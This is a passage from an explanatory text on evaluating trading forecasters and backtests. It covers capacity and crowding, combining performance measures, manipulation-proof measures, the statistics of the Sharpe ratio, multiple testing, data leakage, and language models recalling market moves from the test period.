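Past prices don't include the effect of orders that a simulated trader never placed, so every backtest of capacity needs a model of impact. The result depends heavily on the model's coefficient. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) tested a long-short strategy with $100 million, using a square-root cost with a coefficient of 0.2 times volatility. Impact averaged 8.4 bp a trade and the spread cost another 4 bp, which together cut the Sharpe ratio from 1.57 to 0.78. The strategy stayed profitable up to about $500 million, and a rough calculation from the same figures gives $600 million. The Apple study's coefficient was 0.69, or 0.46 after taking two thirds for the average cost. Using 0.46 in the same calculation reduces the capacity to about $110 million.

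Vangelisti's estimates for an emerging-markets strategy cover a similarly wide range. With a target of 5% a year above the benchmark, a simulation from 1993 to 2004 put threshold capacity at about $22 billion. Vangelisti distrusted the level of the simulated returns, so a second estimate used only the rate at which they fell as assets grew. It came to $6 billion, assuming the real strategy had earned 6.2% with $1 billion. Limiting the fund to 3% of each company's tradable shares gave $13 billion or $23 billion, depending on whether one trusted the simulation. Terminal capacity was infinite, because the simulated fund gradually turned into an index fund as costs rose.

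Checking such estimates against real trades is slow. In Almgren and colleagues' data, the average order cost 4 bp, but a quarter of orders cost less than −11 bp (the price moved in the trader's favour) and a quarter cost more than 19 bp. Their model explained less than 1% of the variation between orders. A trader needs thousands of orders to measure impact with any precision, and by then the market may have changed.

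### Other traders with the same forecast

All traders who use the same forecast share its capacity. *Co-impact* found that the market responds to simultaneous orders as if they were one large order. If five equal traders buy on the same forecast, the break-even size of 0.25% of daily volume applies to their combined order, which leaves 0.05% for each. A trader who doesn't know about the other four will calculate a capacity five times too high. *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) raises this problem for a system that recommends assets to retail investors. The system had a net Sharpe ratio of 1.64 for a €100,000 portfolio, against 1.56 for the list it started from, but giving every user the same list would concentrate demand on thinly traded assets.

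Other investors can also trade first and remove part of the price move. If they take 3 bp of a 10 bp edge, capacity falls to 49% of its earlier level. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that edges will shrink faster as investors adopt AI systems trained on similar data, because their signals will converge. *AlphaAgent* (2025) reports that the ICs of several established signals for Chinese shares fell from between 0.022 and 0.036 to near zero over five years. It attributes the decline to crowding, but the ICs would also have fallen if the patterns had faded for another reason.

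Comparing results before and after trading costs helps distinguish a signal that has reached its capacity from one that has stopped working. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) examined why short-term trend-following, which buys what has recently risen and sells what has fallen, did much worse after 2008. For a strategy trading 1% of market volume with a turnover of 9% a day, square-root costs would lower the yearly Sharpe ratio by only about 0.1. The strategy had also deteriorated in simulations that traded with no delay, so the forecasts had become worse.

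## Combining several measures into one ranking

In the ten-day example, B has the highest net profit and Sharpe ratio after costs, but A trades least and C has the smallest drawdown before costs. Choosing one forecaster means deciding how much each advantage matters. The measures can't simply be added, because a Sharpe ratio is a pure number, a drawdown is a percentage, turnover is a share of the portfolio per period, and capacity is a sum of money.

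### How often the measures agree

The choice of measure matters only if the measures rank the candidates differently. Eling and Schuhmacher (2007), in *Does the Choice of Performance Measure Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds*, compared the Sharpe ratio with measures based on downside risk and drawdown. The rankings were almost identical, even though hedge fund returns are far from normally distributed. Eling, in *Does the Measure Matter in the Mutual Fund Industry?*, found the same for 38,954 funds in seven asset classes and concluded that the Sharpe ratio is generally adequate.

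These ratios rank funds similarly partly because they all have average excess return in the numerator, as Durán Santomil, Lombardero Fernández and Otero González (2022) point out in *Do performance measures matter for stock mutual funds?* Funds differ a lot in average return, so changing the risk measure in the denominator moves few of them far in the ranking. Rankings by alpha could differ significantly.

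Zakamulin (2010), in *The Choice of Performance Measure Does Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds*, disputes the conclusion that Eling and Schuhmacher drew from their high rank correlations. Individual funds can change rank even when two rankings are highly correlated. If two rankings of 149 funds have a rank correlation of 0.95, a fund in the middle of one will typically be about 18 places away in the other. *Assessing Hedge Fund Performance* compared ten measures on 149 funds and found strong correlations, but also many significant changes in rank. Such changes matter little when studying the whole industry but a lot when choosing one fund.

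Agreement between measures also depends on which ones are compared. Caporin and Lisi (2011), in *Comparing and Selecting Performance Measures Using Rank Correlations*, applied 80 measures to American shares. Most of the traditional ones ranked shares almost exactly as the Sharpe ratio did. But some newer ratios divide gains above a threshold by losses below it, and over ten years the rankings from monthly thresholds of −2% and +2% had an average correlation of only 0.15. Versions for aggressive investors, which put little weight on risk, sometimes had negative correlations with the others. The correlations also changed over time, so a measure that is redundant in one period may not be in another.

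Fund returns already have trading costs taken out, so studies of fund rankings don't test whether rankings before and after costs agree. For forecasters, rankings before and after costs can differ much more than rankings by the Sharpe and Sortino ratios do.

### One objective under limits

The simplest way to combine measures is to maximise one and set limits on the others. For example, a firm might choose the forecaster with the highest net Sharpe ratio among those with a drawdown below 20%.

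In *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios*, Zhang, Cheng and Leung (2026) trained 15 models to forecast the next day's return on American shares from 24 predictors, such as recent returns, trading volume and company size. Each day a simulated trader bought the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and shorted the 10% with the lowest. The results below are for five of the models in 2021–2024. TS-RIDGE is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, TS-OLS is the same without the penalty, and the other three are neural networks.

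| Model | Net Sharpe ratio at 20 bp | Turnover a day | Maximum drawdown before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 16% | 36% |
| TS-RIDGE | 0.72 | 71% | 7% |
| TransEnc-8 | 0.39 | 8% | 40% |
| TransEnc-10 | 0.27 | 11% | 46% |
| TS-OLS | −2.41 | 116% | 9% |

With no limits on drawdown or turnover, the LSTM ranks first. TS-RIDGE ranks first under a 20% limit on drawdown, and TransEnc-8 ranks first under a 10% limit on turnover. No model meets both a 20% limit on drawdown and a 50% limit on turnover.

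Limits are easy to explain, and some firms already use them, such as hedge funds that shut down managers at a set drawdown. But a 20% limit accepts a drawdown of 19.9% and rejects one of 20.1%, although drawdown figures are far less precise than that. Whether a forecaster passes also depends on how much the trader holds. A trader who put only 40% as much money behind the LSTM would have had a drawdown of about 17% and the same net Sharpe ratio, so the LSTM would have passed the drawdown limit and ranked first. Adjusting the forecasters to equal risk before applying the limits is therefore fairer.

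### What a forecaster is worth to an investor

A utility function replaces limits with a rate of exchange between return and risk. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor would consider just as good as the risky one. For the investor described earlier, who subtracts a penalty for variance from expected profit, the certainty equivalent above the interest rate is

$$CE = \bar{x} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s_x^2$$

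where $\bar x$ and $s_x$ are the yearly average and standard deviation of excess returns and $\lambda$ is the investor's risk aversion.

Over the benchmark's full test, from March 2020 to December 2024, TS-RIDGE and the LSTM both had a net Sharpe ratio of 0.60. TS-RIDGE had a volatility of 11.1%, so its net return was about 6.7% a year. The LSTM had a volatility of 22.2% and a net return of about 13.3%. With $\lambda = 3$, the LSTM's certainty equivalent is 13.3% − 1.5 × 0.222², or 5.9%.

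The difference between two forecasters' certainty equivalents is the yearly fee the investor would pay to switch from one to the other, because a fixed fee lowers the average return without changing the variance.

| Risk aversion | TS-RIDGE | LSTM | Fee the investor would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% to switch to the LSTM |
| 3 | 4.8% | 5.9% | 1.1% to switch to the LSTM |
| 5 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% to switch to TS-RIDGE |

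A fee is easier to interpret than a difference in Sharpe ratios, and investors can compare it directly with the price of a forecasting service. But these fees arise only because the LSTM portfolio carries twice as much risk, not because of forecasting skill. An investor with a risk aversion of 5 who finds the LSTM too risky can halve the position without paying a fee.

An investor with risk aversion $\lambda$ who can choose the size of the position can get a certainty equivalent of at most $S^2/2\lambda$ from a strategy with Sharpe ratio $S$. With a risk aversion of 3, this is 6.0% for both models, so the fee is zero. The Sharpe ratio can therefore stand in for a utility function. Sharpe showed in 1966 that if returns are normally distributed, the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio also has the highest expected utility, whatever the investor's preferences or wealth (Smetters and Zhang,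 2014).

### The manipulation-proof measure

When returns aren't normally distributed, a manager can raise the Sharpe ratio without making investors better off. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes several ways to do this. A manager can report losses gradually by overvaluing assets that rarely trade. After a lucky start, a manager can move into safe assets for the rest of the period, which protects the high average return and lowers volatility. A manager can also sell options.

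Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how much selling options can raise the Sharpe ratio. In their example, a share index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, and safe assets pay 5%. Holding the index gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. If the manager also sells one-year call options on 84% of the holding, at a strike price 1% above today's level, the ratio rises to 0.731. The manager has no forecast and has only sold most of the gains from a rising market. The ratio could reach 0.748 with an unlimited choice of options.

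In 2007 the same four economists, William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch, published a measure that resists such tricks:

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\lambda)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a period in years, so 1/12 for monthly returns. $\Theta$ is also a certainty equivalent, the yearly return above the interest rate that a safe asset would need to get the same score. When $\lambda$ is 3, the power is −2, so a 1% monthly gain adds about 0.98 to the sum and a 40% monthly loss adds 2.78. Large losses therefore lower the score much more than they would under the variance penalty.

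The formula has four properties that make it hard to manipulate. Higher returns always raise the score. Extra gains raise it by less and less, so a manager can't improve it by borrowing more or taking unrewarded risk. Each period counts separately, so reacting to the results so far doesn't help either. The power function matches the preferences of an investor who is content to hold the market index. To find $\lambda$, the analyst divides the benchmark index's expected return above the safe rate by its variance, with both in logarithmic terms. In the example this is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.15², or about 4.4.

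With that value, holding the index scores 5.0%, while the call seller, who has the higher Sharpe ratio, scores 3.2%. Without information about future returns, no mixture of the index, its options and safe assets can be expected to beat 5.0%.

The protection depends on $\lambda$ fitting the benchmark. According to Rácz, applied studies have used values between 2 and 4. With $\lambda = 3$ in this example, the index would score 6.6%, and an unskilled fund that borrowed to hold about 1.5 times as much would score 7.4%.

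The measure also can't reflect a loss that hasn't happened yet. The option seller who earned 0.8% and 1.2% in alternate months scores 11.9% a year over the first five years with $\lambda = 3$. After the 40% loss, the Sharpe ratio is still positive at 0.2, but $\Theta$ falls to −5.8%. The ordinary certainty-equivalent formula gives about −1% because it doesn't account for the lopsided shape of the returns. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that the measure does penalise the risk of rare, large losses.

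A related statistic, the doubt ratio, can be a warning sign before the crash. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to consider the strategy no better than safe assets. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one. For the option seller's first five years, it is about 5,000. Rácz cites a study by Brown and colleagues in which 34 hedge funds, 2% of the sample, had doubt ratios significantly above 150. Other statistical tests had also flagged 27 of the 34 as suspicious.

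### Weighted scores

An evaluator can combine several measures by first putting them on a common scale, then giving each a weight and adding them up. One scaling method gives the best forecaster on each measure a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0.

Suppose a firm puts 45% of the weight on a high gross Sharpe ratio and 55% on low turnover. The table shows the total scores for three of the models in the benchmark's full test, first when all 15 models are compared and then when only the five in the earlier table are.

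| Model | Gross Sharpe ratio | Turnover a day | Score among 15 models | Score among 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransEnc-8 | 0.71 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LSTM | 0.98 | 17% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| TS-RIDGE | 3.88 | 72% | 0.70 | 0.68 |

TransEnc-8 ranks first among 15 models, but TS-RIDGE ranks first among the five that remain after the worst ten are removed, even though neither model has changed. Removing the worst models narrows the range of Sharpe ratios, so the gap between TS-RIDGE and the others has more effect on the weighted score. A firm that uses weighted scores should therefore set the scale in advance, for example by deciding which Sharpe ratio earns a 0 and which earns a 1.

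Zhang and colleagues prove that putting a weight on low turnover gives the same ranking as subtracting a penalty proportional to turnover from the rest of the score. This lets us check whether a weight is reasonable. With all 15 models in the comparison, the 55% weight is equivalent to a penalty of about 5.8 points of Sharpe ratio for replacing the whole portfolio every day. That corresponds to a trading cost of 25 bp for TS-RIDGE but 50 bp for TransEnc-8, which has twice the volatility. Subtracting actual trading costs from returns avoids this distortion and leaves one fewer measure to weight.

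### Fifteen models and 10,000 sets of weights

Zhang and colleagues dealt with the choice of weights by trying thousands of them. They scored each model on seven criteria:

1. the gross Sharpe ratio
2. the net Sharpe ratio at 20 bp
3. the gross Sharpe ratio when the portfolio weights shares by company size
4. the t-statistic of the model's alpha, ignoring its sign
5. low turnover
6. a small maximum drawdown
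7. the strength of the statistical evidence that the strategy made money, estimated by resampling its returns

They drew 10,000 random sets of seven weights, with every combination equally likely, and resampled the test period in blocks of 20 days to allow for luck. Then they counted how often each model came first.

| Model | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| TransEnc-8 | 35.2% | 69.2% |
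| TS-RIDGE | 19.9% | 29.3% |
| PatchTST-16 | 17.2% | 30.7% |
| LSTM | 16.8% | 69.2% |
| PatchTST-8 | 6.9% | 19.4% |
| TransEnc-10 | 2.2% | 55.4% |

No model ranked first in more than about 36% of the draws. TransEnc-8 ranked first most often, but the LSTM finished in the top three equally often.

The top-ranked model depended heavily on the firm's priorities. TS-RIDGE came first in 99.6% of draws when the random weights favoured returns and in 81.0% when they favoured net performance. When only the weight on turnover was considered, TransEnc-8 overtook TS-RIDGE at a weight of about 0.47. The ranking also depended on market volatility. The LSTM came first in 47.0% of draws on high-volatility days and 0.9% on low-volatility days, while TransEnc-8 came first in 8.9% and 33.7%, respectively.

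PatchTST-16 lost 25% a year before costs, yet it ranked first in about one in six draws of random weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its moderate turnover and light trading costs, but TransEnc-8 had lower turnover and was also ahead on all three Sharpe ratios. PatchTST-16 beats TransEnc-8 on the t-statistic, by 2.9 to 1.6, only because the criterion uses its absolute value. A model that reliably loses money therefore gets as much credit as one that reliably makes it, and randomizing the weights doesn't correct this.

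The criteria also overlap, so giving every combination of weights an equal chance is not neutral. Three of the seven are Sharpe ratios, and turnover counts both by itself and through the net Sharpe ratio.

### How costs and limits changed the winner

Before costs, TS-RIDGE was far ahead. At higher costs the slower models overtook it, as these Sharpe ratios show.

| Trading cost | TS-OLS | TS-RIDGE | LSTM | TransEnc-8 | TransEnc-10 |
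|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 3.88 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 10 bp | 0.08 | 2.23 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 20 bp | −2.32 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 30 bp | −4.72 | −1.04 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 50 bp | −9.49 | −4.30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

At a trading cost of 20 bp, TS-OLS falls from second to 13th of the 15 models. The rank correlation between the models' gross and net Sharpe ratios is about 0.71, much lower than the correlations Eling and Schuhmacher found between different risk ratios. Zhang and colleagues describe their turnover as one-way, so a true cost of 20 bp may correspond to 40 bp in the table, where TS-RIDGE would have lost heavily.

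A more realistic test used the four models with positive net Sharpe ratios at 20 bp, plus TS-OLS for comparison. An optimiser used each model's forecasts to choose a new portfolio every day. The simulated fund had $100 million and held equal amounts long and short, with total positions of at most twice its capital. No position could exceed 1% of the share's daily trading volume, and exposure to the market and to any industry was tightly limited. The optimiser also penalised trading and risk.

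| Model | Simple portfolio: net Sharpe ratio | Constrained portfolio: net Sharpe ratio | Constrained portfolio: turnover a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransEnc-8 | 0.48 | −0.76 | 93% |
| TransEnc-10 | 0.35 | −1.18 | 95% |
| LSTM | 0.60 | −1.25 | 99% |
| TS-RIDGE | 0.60 | −2.37 | 204% |
| TS-OLS | −2.32 | −3.99 | 276% |

All five models lost money with trading costs of 20 bp, and TransEnc-8 lost the least. Adding the costs back gives TransEnc-8 a gross return of about 10% a year and TransEnc-10 about 1%, but the other three lost money even before costs. The volume limit probably explains much of this poor performance, because it pushes the portfolio towards large companies. All five models also had negative net Sharpe ratios when Zhang and colleagues restricted the simple portfolios to the 1,000 largest companies.

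With TransEnc-8, the optimiser also traded several times as much as the simple rule, probably because Zhang and colleagues rescaled the forecasts each day to have the same spread. This removes the information needed to judge whether an expected gain covers the cost of the trade. Strengthening the trading penalty lowered turnover only from 93% to 92%. Rebalancing less often was more effective. With the simple portfolio, trading weekly instead of daily on TS-RIDGE's forecasts raised the net Sharpe ratio from 0.60 to 1.02, higher than any of the five models achieved with daily trading at the same cost.

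Zhang and colleagues then combined the two tests. They reduced each model's share of first places according to how far its constrained Sharpe ratio fell below the best one, and rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. TransEnc-8 got 66.7%, the LSTM 20.9% and TS-RIDGE 9.5%. Because the shares must add up to 100%, this method always puts a model in first place, even when every candidate loses money. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the result as a ranking of losses and do not claim to have found a profitable strategy. A fund that stayed in cash would have had a Sharpe ratio of zero and beaten all five models, and one that held the whole stock market would have had a ratio of 1.14.

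## When a good trading result says little about the forecaster

In the benchmark of 15 forecasting models, TS-RIDGE and the LSTM both had a net Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over almost five years. The standard error for a record of that length is about 0.46, so the true ratio of either model could easily be zero, or above 1.

### How precise a Sharpe ratio is

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out the standard error. For independent, normally distributed returns it is

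$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac{1}{2}SR^2}{T}}$$

where $SR$ is the Sharpe ratio per period and $T$ is the number of periods. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average return. The other term comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation and is tiny when the ratio per period is small.

Forecaster B's ten days give a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.53 with a standard error of $\sqrt{(1+0.14)/10}$, or 0.34. The 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 1.19, which is −2 to 19 in yearly terms. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) treats the ratio multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$ as a t-statistic. B's is 1.69, below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level with ten returns.

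An annualized Sharpe ratio calculated from daily returns has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{Y}$ after $Y$ years, so it takes about $(1.96/SR)^2$ years of trading for a ratio of $SR$ to be significantly above zero.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years until a ratio of this size is significant | Years for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
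| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The last column is longer because luck also works against good forecasters. After 3.8 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has only an even chance of passing the test. Hourly returns instead of daily ones would hardly help, because the average return depends almost entirely on where the account started and finished. (The standard error of 0.7 given earlier for three years applies to yearly returns, which measure the standard deviation poorly. With daily returns it is 0.58.)

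Telling two forecasters apart can take even longer. If their returns have correlation $\rho$, the difference between their ratios has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/Y}$. Distinguishing a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 0.5 takes about 15 years if the correlation is 0.5, but about three years if it is 0.9, because most of the luck is then common to both forecasters.

### Returns that are not independent or not normal

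Lo also corrected the square-root rule for annualising. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between returns $k$ periods apart, the ratio over $q$ periods is

$$SR(q) = SR \times \frac{q}{\sqrt{q + 2\sum_{k=1}^{q-1}(q-k)\rho_k}}$$

which reduces to $\sqrt{q} \times SR$ when all the correlations are zero. Take a monthly ratio of 0.29, which the square-root rule turns into 1.0 a year. If successive months have a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically, the true yearly figure is 0.75. With a correlation of −0.3 it is 1.33. (Benhamou and colleagues give an equivalent formula but describe its effect the wrong way round, and their significance tables for correlated returns have the same mistake.)

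Positive correlation between successive returns also makes a trading record less informative, because part of each return repeats the one before. According to *Standard errors of risk and performance estimators for serially dependent returns*, the usual standard errors are often much too small even when the correlation looks minor. If the correlation between one day's return and the next is 0.2, a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 calculated with the square-root rule needs nearly six years of data to be statistically significant, instead of the four needed when returns are uncorrelated.

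For returns that aren't normal, Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, proposed the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. *What survives honest evaluation* (2026) gives it as

$$PSR(SR^*) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR^*)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3 SR + \frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

Here $SR^*$ is the Sharpe ratio to beat, often zero, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. The kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is 3 for normal returns and higher when extreme returns are more common. Setting $\gamma_3 = 0$ and $\gamma_4 = 3$ gives Lo's formula, with $T-1$ in place of $T$.

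A strategy with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.29 over three years has a probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) against zero of 95% if its returns are normal. If the skewness is −3 and the kurtosis is 15, as they might be for an option seller, the PSR drops to 88%.

The adjustment depends on the record's skewness, which may be misleading. B's three big gains give its ten days a skewness of 0.73 and raise its PSR from 93% to 97%. The option seller from the earlier example has a PSR of nearly 100% until the month of the crash.

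A PSR of 97% also doesn't mean a 97% chance that the forecaster has skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists this confusion among five common errors. Suppose a firm examines 1,000 strategies with four-year records, and 50 have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 while the rest are worthless. About 26 of the good strategies and 24 of the worthless ones will have significantly positive ratios, so a strategy that passes the test has only about a 52% chance of being good.

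### The best of many worthless strategies

Researchers usually show only the best of the 1,000 records, and the expected size of the best result grows with the number of attempts.

Suppose $N$ independent strategies are all worthless. Over $T$ periods, each measured Sharpe ratio is a random draw from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Measured in units of that standard deviation, the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds is

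$$a = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

The best draw tends to land slightly above $a$. For large $N$ it roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, whose average is $a + \gamma b$. The constant $\gamma$ is about 0.577, and $b$ is the distance from $a$ to the level that one draw in $eN$ exceeds, with $e \approx 2.718$. Writing this out gives

$$E[\max{}_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{eN}\right)$$

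Dividing by $\sqrt{Y}$ gives the yearly Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of $N$ worthless strategies:

| Strategies tried | 1-year backtest | 5-year backtest | 20-year backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proved that trying a relatively small number of alternative configurations easily produces a high simulated result. With five years of data, trying 45 strategies that have no real skill is enough for the best one to have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of 1. The paper also notes that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. Each way of trading on the same forecasts would count as an attempt, and Merchant and colleagues had 2,448 ways of trading on a single set.

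*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes two lengths that people often confuse. The minimum track record length is the time one strategy needs to be significantly better than zero, regardless of what else its designer tried. The minimum backtest length also accounts for the number of attempts. It is roughly $2\ln N / SR^2$ years, or about nine years for 100 attempts and a Sharpe ratio of 1. This approximation is cautious, since the longer formula above gives 6.4 years.

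Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is the PSR with a higher hurdle in place of zero:

$$SR^*_0 = \sqrt{V} \times E[\max{}_N]$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the attempts. If the attempts differ only through luck, $V$ is about $1/T$.

Suppose a researcher tries 100 strategies on five years of daily data, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Judged on its own, its PSR against zero is 99.96%. But the hurdle for the best of 100 strategies is 1.13. The ratio exceeds this by only 0.37, with a standard error of 0.45, so the DSR is 79%, below the usual 95% threshold.

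*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 rules for trading the shares of PepsiCo against those of Coca-Cola. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423. A DSR below 0.5 means its Sharpe ratio was lower than would be expected from the best of 901 worthless rules.

The hurdle is much higher when the test is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tests AI models that make quick trading decisions from company news. Its final test lasted 139 days and followed 545 attempts, so the hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized.

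Counting a researcher's attempts is hard. A 20-day average and a 21-day average give nearly the same result, so counting them as two independent attempts sets the hurdle too high. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* therefore estimates an effective number of independent attempts. Researchers probably make the opposite mistake more often, by leaving out failed attempts. To prevent this, *What survives honest evaluation* sends every strategy that its AI agents propose through one program that logs the attempt. Neither method can count the strategies that other people tried on the same data before the researcher began.

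### How backtests held up

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading strategies with their performance over at least six months of later data. The strategies came from Quantopian, a website where amateurs and professionals wrote trading programs. A strategy's backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in its later performance. The more often a user had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest.

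The 2.5% is weak evidence of overfitting, because even backtests that weren't overfitted would predict six months of results badly. Suppose the strategies' true annualized Sharpe ratios are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each strategy has one five-year backtest. The luck in a six-month ratio has a standard deviation of 1.4, nearly three times the spread in skill, so the backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in the six-month results. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting, because luck in the later period doesn't depend on how many backtests the author ran.

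The same assumptions show how much to discount a backtest. Over five years, luck has a standard deviation of 0.45, so on average the true ratio is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.45^2} \approx 55\%$$

of the measured one. A backtest ratio of 1.5 suggests a true ratio of about 0.8, before any allowance for overfitting.

The discount can be larger in practice. Alpha Architect (2018), an investment research website, describes a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The median strategy's performance fell by 73% once it went live. Worse markets or competition from other traders may explain some of the drop, but the banks also chose which strategies to sell, presumably based partly on their backtests.

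### Significance after estimating the forecast

The tests so far treat a strategy's returns as given. When a machine-learning model supplies the forecasts, there is a second source of error, because a different training sample would have produced different forecasts and trades. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) estimate the Sharpe ratio a trading rule would have if it used the true expected returns given the same data. They adjust the average and variance of the strategy's returns so that, to a first approximation, small forecast errors do not shift the estimate.

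They applied the corrected test to nine forecasting methods that use 94 company characteristics and eight economic variables, with monthly American data from 1987 to 2021. One set of strategies adjusted its S&P 500 holding according to the forecast. For these strategies, the usual test found a significant Sharpe ratio for all nine methods, while the corrected test found one for six. The three methods that lost significance were neural networks, although their ratios hardly changed. For one of them, the ratio went from 0.492 to 0.487, but the standard error rose from 0.196 to 0.273, and the t-statistic fell from 2.50 to 1.78.

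In simulations with 500 assets, a conventional test wrongly rejected the true ratio for market timing 34% to 54% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The corrected test rejected it 5% to 7% of the time. Adding more shares didn't fix the problem, because some of the forecast error is common to all of them.

The correction doesn't always weaken the evidence. For the simplest linear model, it raised the t-statistic from 2.55 to 3.59. Among long-short portfolios, five methods beat all three passive benchmarks under both tests, and the best had a ratio of 2.17 after the correction. These figures exclude trading costs, which took most of the profit from similar strategies.

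The ordinary test is enough for someone deciding whether to follow a particular forecaster, because the returns already include the harm done by its errors, but testing whether the data contain usable information requires the correction. For the nine timing strategies, the choice of benchmark mattered more than the choice of test. None had a significantly higher ratio than holding the index, so ratios significantly above zero came mostly from owning shares.

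### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a forecaster has information from after the decision. Longer records and stricter significance tests can't detect it, because the inflated profit is consistent and looks like skill.

Backtests commonly overstate profit by trading on news before it was published. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a share for a day after good earnings news or a better outlook, and shorting it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 bp a trade when the backtest matched each headline to that day's closing price, but lost 6.7 bp a trade when the trader could act only at the next market opening after publication. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first backtest traded at a price set before the news came out.

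Picking test days at random can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose a model forecasts the return over the next 20 days. The outcomes for two neighbouring days share 19 of those 20 days, so they have a correlation of 0.95 even if nobody can predict the price. If the neighbours are in the training data, a model could just average their outcomes and get an R² of about 95% against a forecast of zero. Even without seeing the dates, it can tell which days are close together from slow-moving inputs such as a long-run average price. A random split is also misleading when each row is one share on one day, since the model can learn how the whole market moved that day from the other shares. Testing only on dates after the training data, with a gap at least as long as the forecast horizon, avoids both problems.

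Wang also planted leaks to test a check for them. The check replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones and verifies that the model's inputs before that date stay the same. With dates at fixed points in the year, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data, because the model traded only every fifth day and none of the dates fell on a trading decision. When Wang moved the dates to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

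### Models that remember the test period

A language model can itself be a source of leakage, because its training text may describe what the market did next. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, showed no measurable recall.

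Testing only on later dates avoids this but leaves short records. Several researchers hide the names instead. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, has models trade the 300 large Chinese companies of the CSI 300 index using only price and volume data, and can replace company codes and dates with neutral labels.

The full comparison covered one model, Step-3.5-Flash, over ten periods of about two months. Without market data, the model traded when it had real company codes but kept everything in cash when the codes were hidden. Real codes also changed the reasons it wrote for its trades. It called one company a leader in liquor and mentioned a jump in another share on a particular past date, neither of which was in the data.

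Its returns barely changed, however:

| Information given to the model | Median return, real names | Median return, hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Company codes only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A prepared table of price data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Tools to look up price data | −2.11% | −1.83% |

This model drew on its memory but gained nothing from it. Similarly, Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with real names than without them. Other models could still benefit from what they remember.

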